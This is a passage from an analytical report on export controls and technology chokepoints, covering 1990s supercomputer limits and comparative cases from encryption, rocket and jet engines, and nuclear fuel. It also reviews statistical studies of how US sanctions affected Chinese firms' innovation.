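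GAO objected that the study gave no empirical evidence or analysis for its central claim, that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. The study suggested that officials would lose track of a model once buyers had between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide to test. It said the cost of preventing leaks had become intolerable but never calculated it. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the government had asked for this.

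GAO then surveyed suppliers itself. American companies dominated the world market, and their few competitors were in Japan and Europe, where governments had similar controls. China, India and Russia built only a few machines of their own, and these were slower. GAO concluded that countries like these could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. It also found no evidence that they had illegally upgraded American machines.

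Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough data to assess other countries' military uses. The 1995 study had acknowledged that gap and asked for better information, and its researchers had only about three months for the whole project. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, also defended the study at a September 1998 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He testified that the researchers also had confidential company data that they could not publish. That may be true, but it does not answer GAO's criticism, because outsiders cannot use unpublished data to check the study's conclusion.

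Reinsch's better argument was that GAO had asked the wrong question. GAO had looked for foreign companies making comparable machines, whereas the study examined whether a buyer could get an American machine or the parts to assemble one. Reinsch told the senators that "the secret here is the chips, it's not the box." The Commerce Department was not neutral, because it wanted American companies to export more, but PARAM supports his point. Dallas later made a similar criticism of judging controls by foreign availability.

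GAO was still right that the study had asserted more than it measured. Investigators did sometimes find diverted machines. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and returned to the United States that November. Counting how many machines went missing, and how many of those investigators recovered, would have tested controllability much better than counting how many were sold.

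### How the forecast fared

The researchers repeated their analysis in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." Fast computers had many military uses, but it was increasingly difficult to find a use that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impractical without a machine that governments could still control.

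Reinsch told the Senate that what Goodman had predicted in 1995 "has happened." Manufacturers had by then sold a few thousand computers of 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS and hundreds above 10,000. These figures fit the forecast that L would reach about 7,500 MTOPS, but the study had defined control so loosely that they would also have fit a somewhat higher or lower forecast.

The later record is clearer, and the table, based on McLoughlin and Fergusson, shows how far the United States raised its limit. The first two figures come from its general definition of a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a license. The 1996 and 1999 limits applied only to civilian buyers.

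| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Manufacturers lobbied hard for every increase, so the limit shows what officials chose to allow and does not directly measure what they could control. But officials reportedly raised it to 190,000 MTOPS because a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips had that rating. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, enough for some of the military tasks for which the 1995 study aimed to preserve controls.

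The forecast was therefore right that the uncontrollable level would rise, but it probably underestimated how fast. If that level was roughly 190,000 MTOPS at the start of 2002, it had doubled about every 14 months since mid-1995, twice as fast as the study implied. By December 2000, GAO had come to agree that the system for controlling computer exports was ineffective, and its report that month recommended dropping MTOPS as the measure. GAO's earlier complaint also still applied, because the law did not define "widely available" or "controllable."

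The suppliers kept their technical lead long after they lost the ability to deny rivals access to the technology. In early 2005, the three record-setting supercomputers that McLoughlin and Fergusson list all came from American or Japanese companies. Rapid progress in chips had helped to keep Soviet copyists behind, since they had to reproduce each generation themselves. India could buy each new generation, so the same progress made its computers faster. Rapid progress seems to protect a chokepoint only if the rival cannot buy the improved parts.

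Officials still hoped most to control software. In 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged existing software controls more reliable than limits based on MTOPS. This agreed with what Goodman and colleagues had written about source code in 1994. Proprietary software still helps protect suppliers of AI processors.

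## Cases compared: encryption, space launch, nuclear fuel and jet engines

Supercomputers became hard to control once buyers could assemble them from ordinary chips. Rocket engines, nuclear fuel and jet engines cannot be made from similarly cheap, ordinary parts, while strong encryption does not need a factory. Comparing these last four technologies shows how much the difficulty of making something matters compared with the politics of withholding it.

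*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, Takshashila Institution, Bengaluru, February 2026) offers a theory to test on these four cases. It sorts cases with two matrices. One classifies the countries withholding a technology by how much of the supply chain they control and how closely they cooperate.

| | Close cooperation | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High control of supply** | "Iron gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile bloc": supercomputers for India |
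| **Low control of supply** | "Paper wall": biotechnology | "Hollow threat": encryption |

The other describes the target, by its research capability and its access to other partners.

| | Many other partners | Few other partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong research** | "Resilient transformer": India in space | "Determined innovator": India in nuclear technology |
| **Weak research** | "Dependent opportunist": Pakistan in nuclear weapons and missiles | "Vulnerable dependent": North Korea in chips |

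Denial should work best when an iron gate faces a vulnerable dependent. Goswami advises governments to attempt a complete cut-off only if their coalition controls enough of the world's production capacity, and uses 70 percent as the threshold. The threshold is only illustrative, and Goswami wants governments to replace it with one derived from data. Clayton and colleagues' formula suggests that 70 percent is low for a supplier seeking leverage. With an elasticity of 3, losing 70 percent of an import raises its cost to 1.8 times the old level, while losing 95 percent raises it to 4.5 times.

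### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the decade companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were about 40 bits or shorter. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 13 days, but it would need about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key, the length used in software that Americans could buy at home.

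Strong encryption cost almost nothing extra to produce compared with the weak version. Goswami describes cryptographic schemes as "just math that any competent programmer can implement," and many programmers lived outside the United States. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000. Later that year it chose a Belgian design as the new encryption standard for its own use. No foreign government had to fund a catch-up program, because foreign cryptographers were not behind.

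Goswami concludes that the policy was more posture than constraint. This is slightly unfair, because the limits weakened security for other users even though they had very little effect on people trying to get around them. Many people abroad used the weak export versions of American browsers because those were the versions they had downloaded. Some web servers kept accepting the short keys for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force connections to use them.

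### Rocket engines for India

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which engineers have to keep extremely cold. Its exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometers a second, against roughly 3 for fuels that keep at ordinary temperatures. If a rocket's last stage has to gain another 4 kilometers a second, the share of its starting mass that reaches the final speed is

e^(−4/v),

where v is the exhaust speed. That is 40 percent with the cryogenic engine and 26 percent without it. From a starting mass of 20 tonnes, about 8 tonnes arrive instead of 5, including the empty stage. For a country that wanted to launch its own heavy communications satellites, the difference was large.

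Western governments worried that know-how for space launch would also help build missiles. According to Goswami, restrictions on India began in the 1970s and became much broader in 1987, when the main suppliers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia was still outside the regime in 1991, when its space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India cryogenic engines and the know-how to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies in 1992. Russia gave way in 1993 and sold India finished engines without the know-how.

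India then developed its own engine. The first one to fly failed in April 2010, and another worked in January 2014, about twenty years after the deal for Russian know-how fell through. Goswami finds that India's space agency, ISRO, achieved near-autonomy in two decades by spending roughly 60 percent of its effort on domestic research and 40 percent on other sources. Before its own engine was ready, India used the finished Russian engines to fly and improve the rest of the rocket.

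Denial therefore held for a long time, but it gave the suppliers little leverage because India could pay European companies to launch its heavy satellites. Lacking the engine cost India money and made it less independent, but didn't keep its satellites on the ground. The PSLV, which won most of India's commercial launch customers, is an expendable rocket with no cryogenic engine. Its success shows that India was good at rockets, but doesn't show that the embargo was the reason. Goswami nevertheless also treats India's cheap commercial launches as an example of denial backfiring, and credits them partly to reusable technology.

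### Nuclear fuel for India and Iraq

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Both countries had meant their help for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinated controls on reactors, materials and the equipment for making fuel. Goswami considers these controls an almost textbook example of an iron gate.

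India had a national laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, and a steady supply of trained engineers. Over the following decades it learned to enrich uranium, produce heavy water, fabricate fuel, and design and build reactors. Goswami says this was slow and costly and took money from other development goals. Goswami also says Russia helped at important moments before it joined the NSG, but the Soviet Union was a founding member, so any such help came from inside the coalition.

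In 2008 the United States and India concluded a civil nuclear agreement, and the NSG allowed its members to trade with India again. Goswami reads this as an admission of defeat. That is right about weapons, since India tested several more in 1998. But India also made concessions to get foreign fuel. It had mastered the fuel cycle but lacked enough uranium, and its reactors were running well below capacity, so it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors. The suppliers had failed to deny India the technology, but they still had leverage because India needed their uranium.

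Iraq in the 1980s is a much less convincing success for export controls than Goswami implies. Goswami contrasts it with India, saying that Iraq had "no real labs or partners" and that the suppliers defeated it completely through export controls, intelligence operations and finally military force. But Iraq did have partners, including France, which built it a research reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Iraq then started a secret enrichment program, using both an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the Second World War and centrifuge know-how bought from German engineers. Inspectors uncovered the full extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

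The export controls also had gaps. The NSG did not meet between 1978 and 1991, and it agreed on controls for dual-use machinery only in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. Iraq's weak industry probably slowed its program, but bombing, war and inspections ended it, so we do not know how long export controls alone would have held Iraq back.

### China's fighter engines

A jet engine's turbine blades have to withstand temperatures around 1,600°C and forces of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours, according to an analyst quoted in Kok's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (2026). Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of a special alloy, and China struggles to do this consistently in quantity. Four Western firms dominate the business: GE Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney in the United States, Rolls-Royce in Britain and Safran in France. According to Aakash's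 *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, their engines have powered most of the world's aircraft for half a century, while the Soviet and then Russian industry has stayed about a decade behind.

China's push for a modern jet engine began in about 1986. The War Zone's *China's J-15 Naval Fighter Is Now Powered By Locally Made Engines* traces the history of its first success, the WS-10. Engineers first flew one on a test aircraft in 2001 or 2002, with a Russian engine on the other side as a backup. The WS-10 became standard on a Chinese fighter, the J-11B, in late 2009, about 23 years after the push began.

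China also relied on Russian engines for decades, and Asia Sentinel's *China Still Borrows From the West For Highest Tech* reports that more than 200 Chinese strike aircraft still use a British design, the Rolls-Royce Spey. Having other suppliers kept the air force flying, but it may also have made a domestic engine less urgent. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, still judged China's achievements "relatively limited," although the gap had started to narrow.

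The gap in fighter engines has visibly narrowed. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli wrote in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat) that the J-15 naval fighter had so little thrust that it had to take off from its carrier with half its fuel or half its missiles. They added that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China has since put domestic engines in the J-15, and it flies its single-engine J-10C on the domestic WS-10, so it evidently trusts that engine.

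FlightGlobal reported in September 2025 that the WS-20 engine powers a tanker version of China's Y-20 transport and that the WS-19 is in development for the J-35 stealth fighter, which uses an interim engine. In January 2026 the manufacturer of the J-20 stealth fighter released pictures of one flying with what appeared to be the long-delayed WS-15. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) notes that the aircraft was in yellow primer, which usually means a production or acceptance flight.

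At the Zhuhai airshow, which opened on December 7, 2026, the state engine maker AECC unveiled a new high-thrust fighter engine called the Tianshan. *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the engine is already on China's advanced fighters and that AECC considers it comparable to the best foreign engines. It also quotes an air force expert saying that the J-20A has a domestic high-thrust engine. That description could fit either the WS-15 or the WS-10 that Newdick saw on the aircraft rehearsing for the show.

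A good engine needs durability as well as thrust. Steve Russell, who runs GE's advanced projects unit, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines need an overhaul after hundreds of hours and American ones after thousands. GE was competing for government money to develop a new engine, so Russell had reason to stress both the American lead and the danger of losing it. But his estimate fits China's long trouble with materials, and it would explain why China's fighter engines are so far ahead of its airliner engines.

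If an engine needs an overhaul every 500 hours, a fighter that flies 200 hours a year can go two and a half years between overhauls. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would need one every two months, and no airline could make money that way. An air force can solve the problem by buying spare engines and hiring mechanics.

### What powers the C919

The C919 is China's competitor to the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 Max. Every C919 in airline service uses the LEAP-1C engine, made by CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran. The intended Chinese replacement for that engine is AECC's CJ-1000A.

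In 2011, Chinese state media expected a domestic engine for large airliners to enter service around 2020. AECC finished assembling the first demonstrator in December 2017, and its core was running at 6,600 revolutions a minute by the following spring. FlightGlobal's *C919's local engine alternative powered up* reported plans for 24 more prototypes. According to AirInsight, AECC sped up the project in late 2022 and hoped to certify the engine in 2025.

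It missed that date as well. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that the engine has passed most of its airworthiness tests and should win Chinese certification in 2027 or 2028. Flight trials on the C919 come after that. Replacing the engines of a certified airliner counts as a major design change, so engineers must recheck how the wings, structure and flight controls behave. Kok cites an analyst who expects mass production around 2030 and international certification years later.

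The project has not lacked money. China created AECC in 2016 with about $7.5 billion, according to the blog Residual Research, after spending about $22 billion on a fighter engine. The CJ-1000A is meant to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but only years of airline service can show whether it does so reliably.

Washington tested this dependence in May 2025 by suspending LEAP-1C sales to China during the trade war, then restored them in July. Comac, the C919's manufacturer, had promised up to 75 deliveries that year and later cut the target to 25. It delivered 13 according to Bloomberg, as cited by Kok, or 15 according to ch-aviation. The ban cannot explain all of the shortfall, because it lasted about two months and Comac had stockpiled engines. ch-aviation also attributes it to a shortage of workers and delays at other foreign suppliers. The effect of an engine ban was clearer in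 2020, when Canada refused to license Pratt & Whitney engines for the MA700, a Chinese propeller airliner, and left the project's future uncertain.

Richard Aboulafia, an American aerospace consultant, doubts that the CJ-1000A will be commercially viable and told Kok that it could turn out to be "just a kind of emergency backup device" in case China loses access to Western engines. Even a backup would reduce Western leverage. If Chinese airlines could keep flying new C919s on an engine that burns more fuel and needs more repairs, a ban would raise their costs instead of stopping deliveries. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, similarly says in 于's article that China wants an assured supply and more choice, and does not mean to replace every imported engine.

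### Where the matrices work and where they fail

Encryption fits Goswami's matrices best. The United States controlled little of the supply and had limited support from other governments, and its restrictions failed.

India's two cases fit less well. Goswami describes the suppliers of both space and nuclear technology as strong and united, so the matrices distinguish the cases only by India's access to partners. India should therefore have caught up faster in space, where it had Russia, and it apparently did. The engine took about twenty years, while the nuclear restrictions lasted 34. But those restrictions ended with a diplomatic agreement, and India had been running reactors it built itself since the 1980s. Dating catch-up by the hardware makes the difference much smaller. Russia is also hard to classify as a partner because it supplied engines freely but shared almost no know-how.

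Jet engines fit the matrices worst. China has strong research and had several foreign suppliers of military engines, which puts it in the same cell as India's space program. Yet it took more than two decades to develop its first successful fighter engine, and it still has no airliner in service with a domestic engine. The matrices don't account for how hard a product is to make. Goswami advises governments to concentrate on technologies that are difficult to reverse-engineer, but that difficulty doesn't affect which cell a case falls in.

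The 70 percent threshold does not help much either. Suppliers of airliner engines and nuclear technology are well above it, while suppliers of encryption probably were not. A government may be able to use it to recognize when denial is hopeless, but not to distinguish a chokepoint that lasts ten years from one that lasts forty. Goswami gives another illustrative number for targets, saying they should usually give up on a domestic product that will take more than 8 to 12 years to become competitive abroad. India's rocket engine and China's jet engines would both have exceeded that limit.

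There is also too much room for judgment about where a case belongs. Goswami puts American chip controls in the weak-cooperation cell in one passage and, at least at first sight, in the strongest cell in another. Supercomputers for India are in the fragile bloc because the controls were supposedly mostly American, although Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate with Washington.

### Scoring the cases

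The table scores these cases, and the two computing cases from the Cold War and the 1990s, on the seven candidate factors. A high score on any of the first five factors should favor the supplier. A high score for resources should favor the rival, and the effect of a fast-moving frontier is disputed.

| Case | Capital intensity | Learning curve | Few, united suppliers | System integration | Complements | Rival's resources | Speed of frontier |
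|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Supercomputers, India | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cryogenic engines, India | Medium | High | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Nuclear fuel cycle, India | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Nuclear fuel cycle, Iraq | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
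| Fighter engines, China | High | High | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Airliner engines, China | High | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Soviet computing | High | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

The outcomes were as follows.

| Case | Denial | Supplier's lead | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Failed almost at once | Small from the start | Almost none |
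| Supercomputers, India | Failed for useful machines within years | Lasted | Eroded |
| Cryogenic engines, India | Held for about 20 years | Lasted | Weak throughout |
| Nuclear fuel cycle, India | Failed over decades | Lasted in part | Survived through uranium |
| Nuclear fuel cycle, Iraq | Leaked until war ended the program | Lasted | Unclear |
| Fighter engines, China | Failed after about 23 years | Shrinking | Mostly gone |
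| Airliner engines, China | Rarely attempted | Lasts | Strong |
| Soviet computing | Leaked throughout | Lasted | Limited |

The steepness of the learning curve separates the cases best. Denial failed within years where production took little practice, while rivals needed decades or never finished where it took a lot. System integration ranks the cases almost identically, differing only for nuclear fuel, where a country can master enrichment, heavy water and fuel fabrication one plant at a time. Scores for capital intensity are never more than one step from those for the learning curve. Eight cases with such similar scores cannot show which of the three factors determined the outcomes.

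*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, graded China's progress in ten sectors that the government had targeted for a decade. It is a better comparison in one respect. The same government used many of the same methods in every sector, so differences between sectors are less likely to reflect the rival's resources. China met most of its goals in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medical products, ships and space equipment. Results were mixed in aviation, new materials and chips. Blaugher and colleagues attribute the misses to a few strong incumbents, heavy upfront investment, and the incumbents' closely guarded, specialized intellectual property. Those three barriers also tend to occur together, so the study has the same problem as the previous comparison.

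Even within aviation, the results of spending seem to vary widely by product. In testimony to the commission whose staff wrote that study, Aboulafia (2025) credited China with remarkable progress in drones but very little in heavy helicopters.

The rival's resources are a poor predictor on their own. China had far more money than India and has spent longer on jet engines than India did on its rocket engine. But China was attempting something harder, so the comparison doesn't show that money is useless. A chokepoint seems to need united suppliers, but their unity doesn't guarantee that it will survive. The encryption chokepoint had no united suppliers and collapsed, while cases that scored high on supplier unity ended in every possible way.

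China's fighter and airliner engines are the most informative pair, because the same country, and since 2016 the same company, has been making both. Much of the physics and many of the materials are similar. The main difference is what customers will accept. An air force can accept a short-lived engine and maintain it with its own mechanics, while an airline needs low fuel bills, certification and a repair network. The table counts this difference under complements, which score high only in airliner engines and Soviet computing, two of the cases where the rival stayed furthest behind. Part of it is a separate factor, which is how poor a substitute the rival can accept. India, for example, needed only a few working rocket engines, and a nuclear weapons program needs no paying customers.

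### How the choice of cases could mislead

Suppliers often impose controls on countries that have just shown they can manage without the suppliers' help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, was formed because India's 1974 nuclear test succeeded. Embargoed countries are therefore unusually capable as a group, which makes controls look less effective than they are. The controls' greatest successes are the countries that expected an embargo and never started a program, but these cases leave little evidence to study.

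How long each case took also depends partly on the choice of start and end dates. China's fighter engine took 23 years to reach regular service counting from 1986, but only seven or eight counting from the first test flight. If the CJ-1000A is certified in 2028, it will have taken twelve years counting from AECC's founding in 2016, or at least seventeen counting from the older plans. Merging the fighter and airliner engines into one case would hide the most useful contrast in the table.

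Hindsight also biases the scores. Someone who knows that India took so long is more likely to rate the learning curve for rocket engines as high. Engineers who did not know the outcomes would be fairer judges.

Western companies have mostly been glad to sell China engines for its airliners, so Chinese airlines have had little reason to try a domestic one. This sets jet engines apart from the other cases, and the scores do not reflect it. The 2025 ban lasted two months, which is too short to show what a long embargo would do. A long embargo would not ground existing C919s at first, but it would leave Comac with aircraft it could not deliver and give Chinese airlines a reason to accept a domestic engine they would otherwise refuse.

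## Statistical studies of firms cut off from technology

A cut-off denies a rival's companies a product, but it also gives them a reason to pay for a domestic one. If that incentive is strong enough, using a chokepoint shortens its life. Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge* that restricting critical technologies can "spur breakthroughs that sanctions aim to stop." Historical cases cannot show whether a cut-off sped up a rival's progress, because nobody knows, for example, how soon India would have built a rocket engine if Russia had sold it the know-how. Economists have tried to estimate the effect from the records of thousands of Chinese companies, but they disagree about whether it exists.

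### How to estimate the effect of a cut-off

Chinese applicants filed almost 1.6 million patents in 2022, up from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s, according to the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). Almost any group of Chinese firms will therefore have more patents after a cut-off than before it. To allow for this, economists compare the change at affected firms with the change at similar unaffected firms over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

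Suppose firms that lost an American supplier went from 10 patents a year to 16, while similar firms that kept theirs went from 8 to 12. The second group gained 4 patents without a cut-off, so researchers would attribute only 2 of the affected firms' 6 extra patents to it. That estimate is right only if both groups would have gained the same number had there been no cut-off. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups' patent counts moved in parallel beforehand. The cut-off must also not affect the comparison firms, which is hard to guarantee when they compete with the affected firms or sell to them.

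### Controlled products and spared products

In June 2007 the United States began requiring licenses to export certain goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. The 2006 draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories. Officials cut the list to 59 after reviewing each product's military value, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere.

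*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare two groups of firms. The affected firms were Chinese companies that had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The comparison firms had imported some of the 18 dropped products and none of the controlled ones.

The rule reduced trade sharply, partly because many American exporters could not tell which customers had military ties and avoided risky sales. Relative to the comparison firms, affected firms' imports of controlled products fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American supply. Over the same period, affected firms raised research and development spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents related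 to the controlled products rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent. Private companies accounted for most of this response. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent.

Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products increased their related patent applications by 361 percent, but their other patents did not increase significantly. This is the most direct evidence that controls speed up the erosion of a chokepoint, because these firms would have to make the substitutes.

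The supplier result is weaker than it looks, however. The increase is 0.07 applications per firm, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the 2014 network to the earlier years. That network would include companies that won customers with a substitute developed after 2007, but it might miss those that tried and failed. The suppliers' R&D spending also did not rise measurably, although a rise would be expected if they were working hard on replacements.

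For the importing firms, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Only about a third of them reported any R&D spending before 2007, and the formula used to include those reporting zero makes the percentage depend partly on the unit of currency. When Liu and colleagues compared affected firms only with very similar ones, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in R&D spending did not. The spared products are also an imperfect comparison, because officials spared them partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to get elsewhere. The results held when the study controlled for differences in trade, tariffs and market concentration across industries.

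### Blacklisting whole companies

The United States has relied more on the Entity List since 2018. Firms need a license to supply American goods or technology to the foreign companies and institutions on the list, and officials usually refuse to grant one. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that the United States never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but has averaged 140 a year since.

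Cao and colleagues matched blacklisted Chinese firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Blacklisting reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. The entire decline came from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States, and those collaborations became less frequent after the blacklisting. Blacklisted firms without American collaborators did not patent less and may have patented more. This suggests that losing access to collaborators hurt firms more than losing access to parts.

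Blacklisting reduced patenting less among firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents, and among firms in sectors where China was closer to the American level of technology. If a government waits until a rival company is a serious threat, blacklisting may therefore have little effect on that company's research.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that blacklisting had no significant effect on R&D spending at publicly traded Chinese companies between 2015 and 2022. Blacklisted companies' total assets fell by about 6 percent in the first year, though this result disappeared under a different statistical method, and their government subsidies rose by about 23 percent.

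Several earlier studies concluded that blacklisted firms became more innovative, often on the evidence that their R&D rose as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang argue that this share may have risen only because the firms shrank. If a company keeps spending $6 million on R&D while its assets fall from $100 million to $94 million, its R&D share rises from 6 to 6.4 percent without any extra research.

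The study's sample excludes Huawei because its shares are not publicly traded, but the study does report the company's R&D budget. The budget rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before Washington blacklisted Huawei, and reached 161.5 billion in 2022. Huawei kept spending heavily while its sales suffered, but the figures do not show an acceleration, since the budget grew about 19 percent a year before the blacklisting and 12 percent a year after it.

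Albertson and colleagues found much greater financial harm. Blacklisting reduced firms' revenue by 58 percent on average, their employment by 33 percent and their assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, but this is weak evidence that blacklisted firms survive, because the sample included only firms with at least three years of data after blacklisting and so left out any that had quickly collapsed. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data.

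A 58 percent loss of revenue is hard to reconcile with Hayakawa and Yang's finding that income did not change significantly. Timing explains only part of the gap, since Albertson and colleagues found a 35 percent loss in the first year. Their sample included private companies, and the average blacklisted firm had only about 640 employees. Hayakawa and Yang treated every publicly traded company in a blacklisted group as affected, including some that could still legally buy American technology, which would make the estimated effect smaller. Some blacklisted firms may also have moved business to new affiliates, which Albertson and colleagues could not track. Their estimate would then overstate the damage.

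*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a Peking University study by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, comes closest to supporting the view that controls backfire. It covers 46 publicly traded companies on the Entity List, along with their suppliers and competitors. Patenting increased at the blacklisted companies, at their Chinese suppliers, and at Chinese competitors that imported the same restricted goods. State-owned firms led the gains among suppliers and competitors, whereas private firms had led the response to the 2007 rule. Around the announcements, the Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 percent more than expected and the American suppliers' shares fell 2.93 percent. Investors apparently expected Chinese companies to take over some of the lost business.

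### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What Washington restricted | Measure of innovation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 products | R&D spending; patent applications in China | Both rose |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies | Invention patents, also adjusted for citations | Fell |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies | R&D spending | No significant change |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Companies | Invention patents | Rose |

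A company that lost access to one product in 2007 could still buy other American goods and work with American engineers, while blacklisting cut a company off from most American technology and frightened away its partners. Both kinds of control give a firm a reason to innovate, but blacklisting also takes away much of what the firm needs to innovate. This probably explains much of the difference between the 2007 study and the World Bank's, but it cannot explain why two studies of the Entity List reached opposite conclusions about patents.

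The studies' results also depend on how they count patents. The 2007 study included utility models, a Chinese category for smaller improvements that are easier to patent. The World Bank study counted only invention patents and judged their quality from filings at the American, European and international offices. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that patent families, which link filings of the same invention in different countries, capture only 1 percent of the patents filed in China. A study of internationally filed patents can therefore find a decline while the other 99 percent are growing. But utility models alone do not explain the 2007 result, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in applications that were later granted as invention patents.

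The Entity List expanded during a tariff war. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. If blacklisted firms were also more exposed to tariffs, some of the harm that studies attribute to export controls came from tariffs. The World Bank study and Hayakawa and Yang account for changes that affect a whole industry in a given year, but not for differences in tariff exposure among firms in the same industry.

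Subsidies can distort the comparison in the other direction, because blacklisted firms may keep up their research only because they receive government money. A forecast of how long a chokepoint will last should count this aid as part of the control's effect if the control prompted it, since a government would probably respond the same way again.

Blacklisting also affected the comparison firms. Cao and colleagues found that it slightly reduced patenting by other Chinese firms in the same technology fields, which makes the harm to blacklisted firms look smaller than it was. If competitors instead patented more in response, as the Peking University study found, the harm would look larger than it was.

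A more basic problem is that difference-in-differences cannot measure effects shared by both groups. If American controls persuaded Beijing to fund the entire chip industry, blacklisted and other firms would both benefit, and the comparison would miss much of the effect. Hayakawa and Yang mention this as a possible reason for their result. The comparison could also overstate the effect if affected firms hired engineers away from unaffected ones, because the gap between the groups would grow even if the country as a whole invented no more than before.

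Findings are more consistent for the companies that could replace American suppliers. The 2007 study and the Peking University study both found more patenting by Chinese suppliers of affected firms. In the World Bank study, patents rose in the technology fields that blacklisted fields draw on and fell in the fields that build on them. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, found that blacklisted companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Each result has weaknesses, but the studies use different data and reach similar conclusions. Controls probably speed up domestic suppliers' work on substitutes, even when they hurt the targeted companies.

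### From patents to a working substitute

A patent is at most evidence that someone had an idea worth protecting. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) points out that patent counts also reflect commercial strategy, export plans and government incentives. For example, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the fields that Washington restricted. The most likely reason is that American firms expected to sell less there, which made Chinese patents less valuable to them.

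Researchers also disagree about the quality of Chinese patents. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, conclude that the patents have become narrower and less innovative. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, examined only technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical. In those fields, Chinese patenting was strongly associated with other measures of progress, and the quality of Chinese patents had not declined relative to that of American ones. Both findings can be true if the weakest patents are in other fields. The second finding is more relevant to chokepoints, and it is evidence against dismissing the growth in patents as paperwork.

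A firm can hold good patents and still have no substitute for the technology it was cut off from. It might patent a better valve for a chipmaking tool, for example, but be unable to make the tool run reliably. Patents also leave out tacit knowledge, and a firm could solve a hard manufacturing problem without patenting anything. The extra patents on other subjects after 2007 may come from companies that redesigned their products to avoid the missing part, which would weaken the chokepoint without reproducing the technology.

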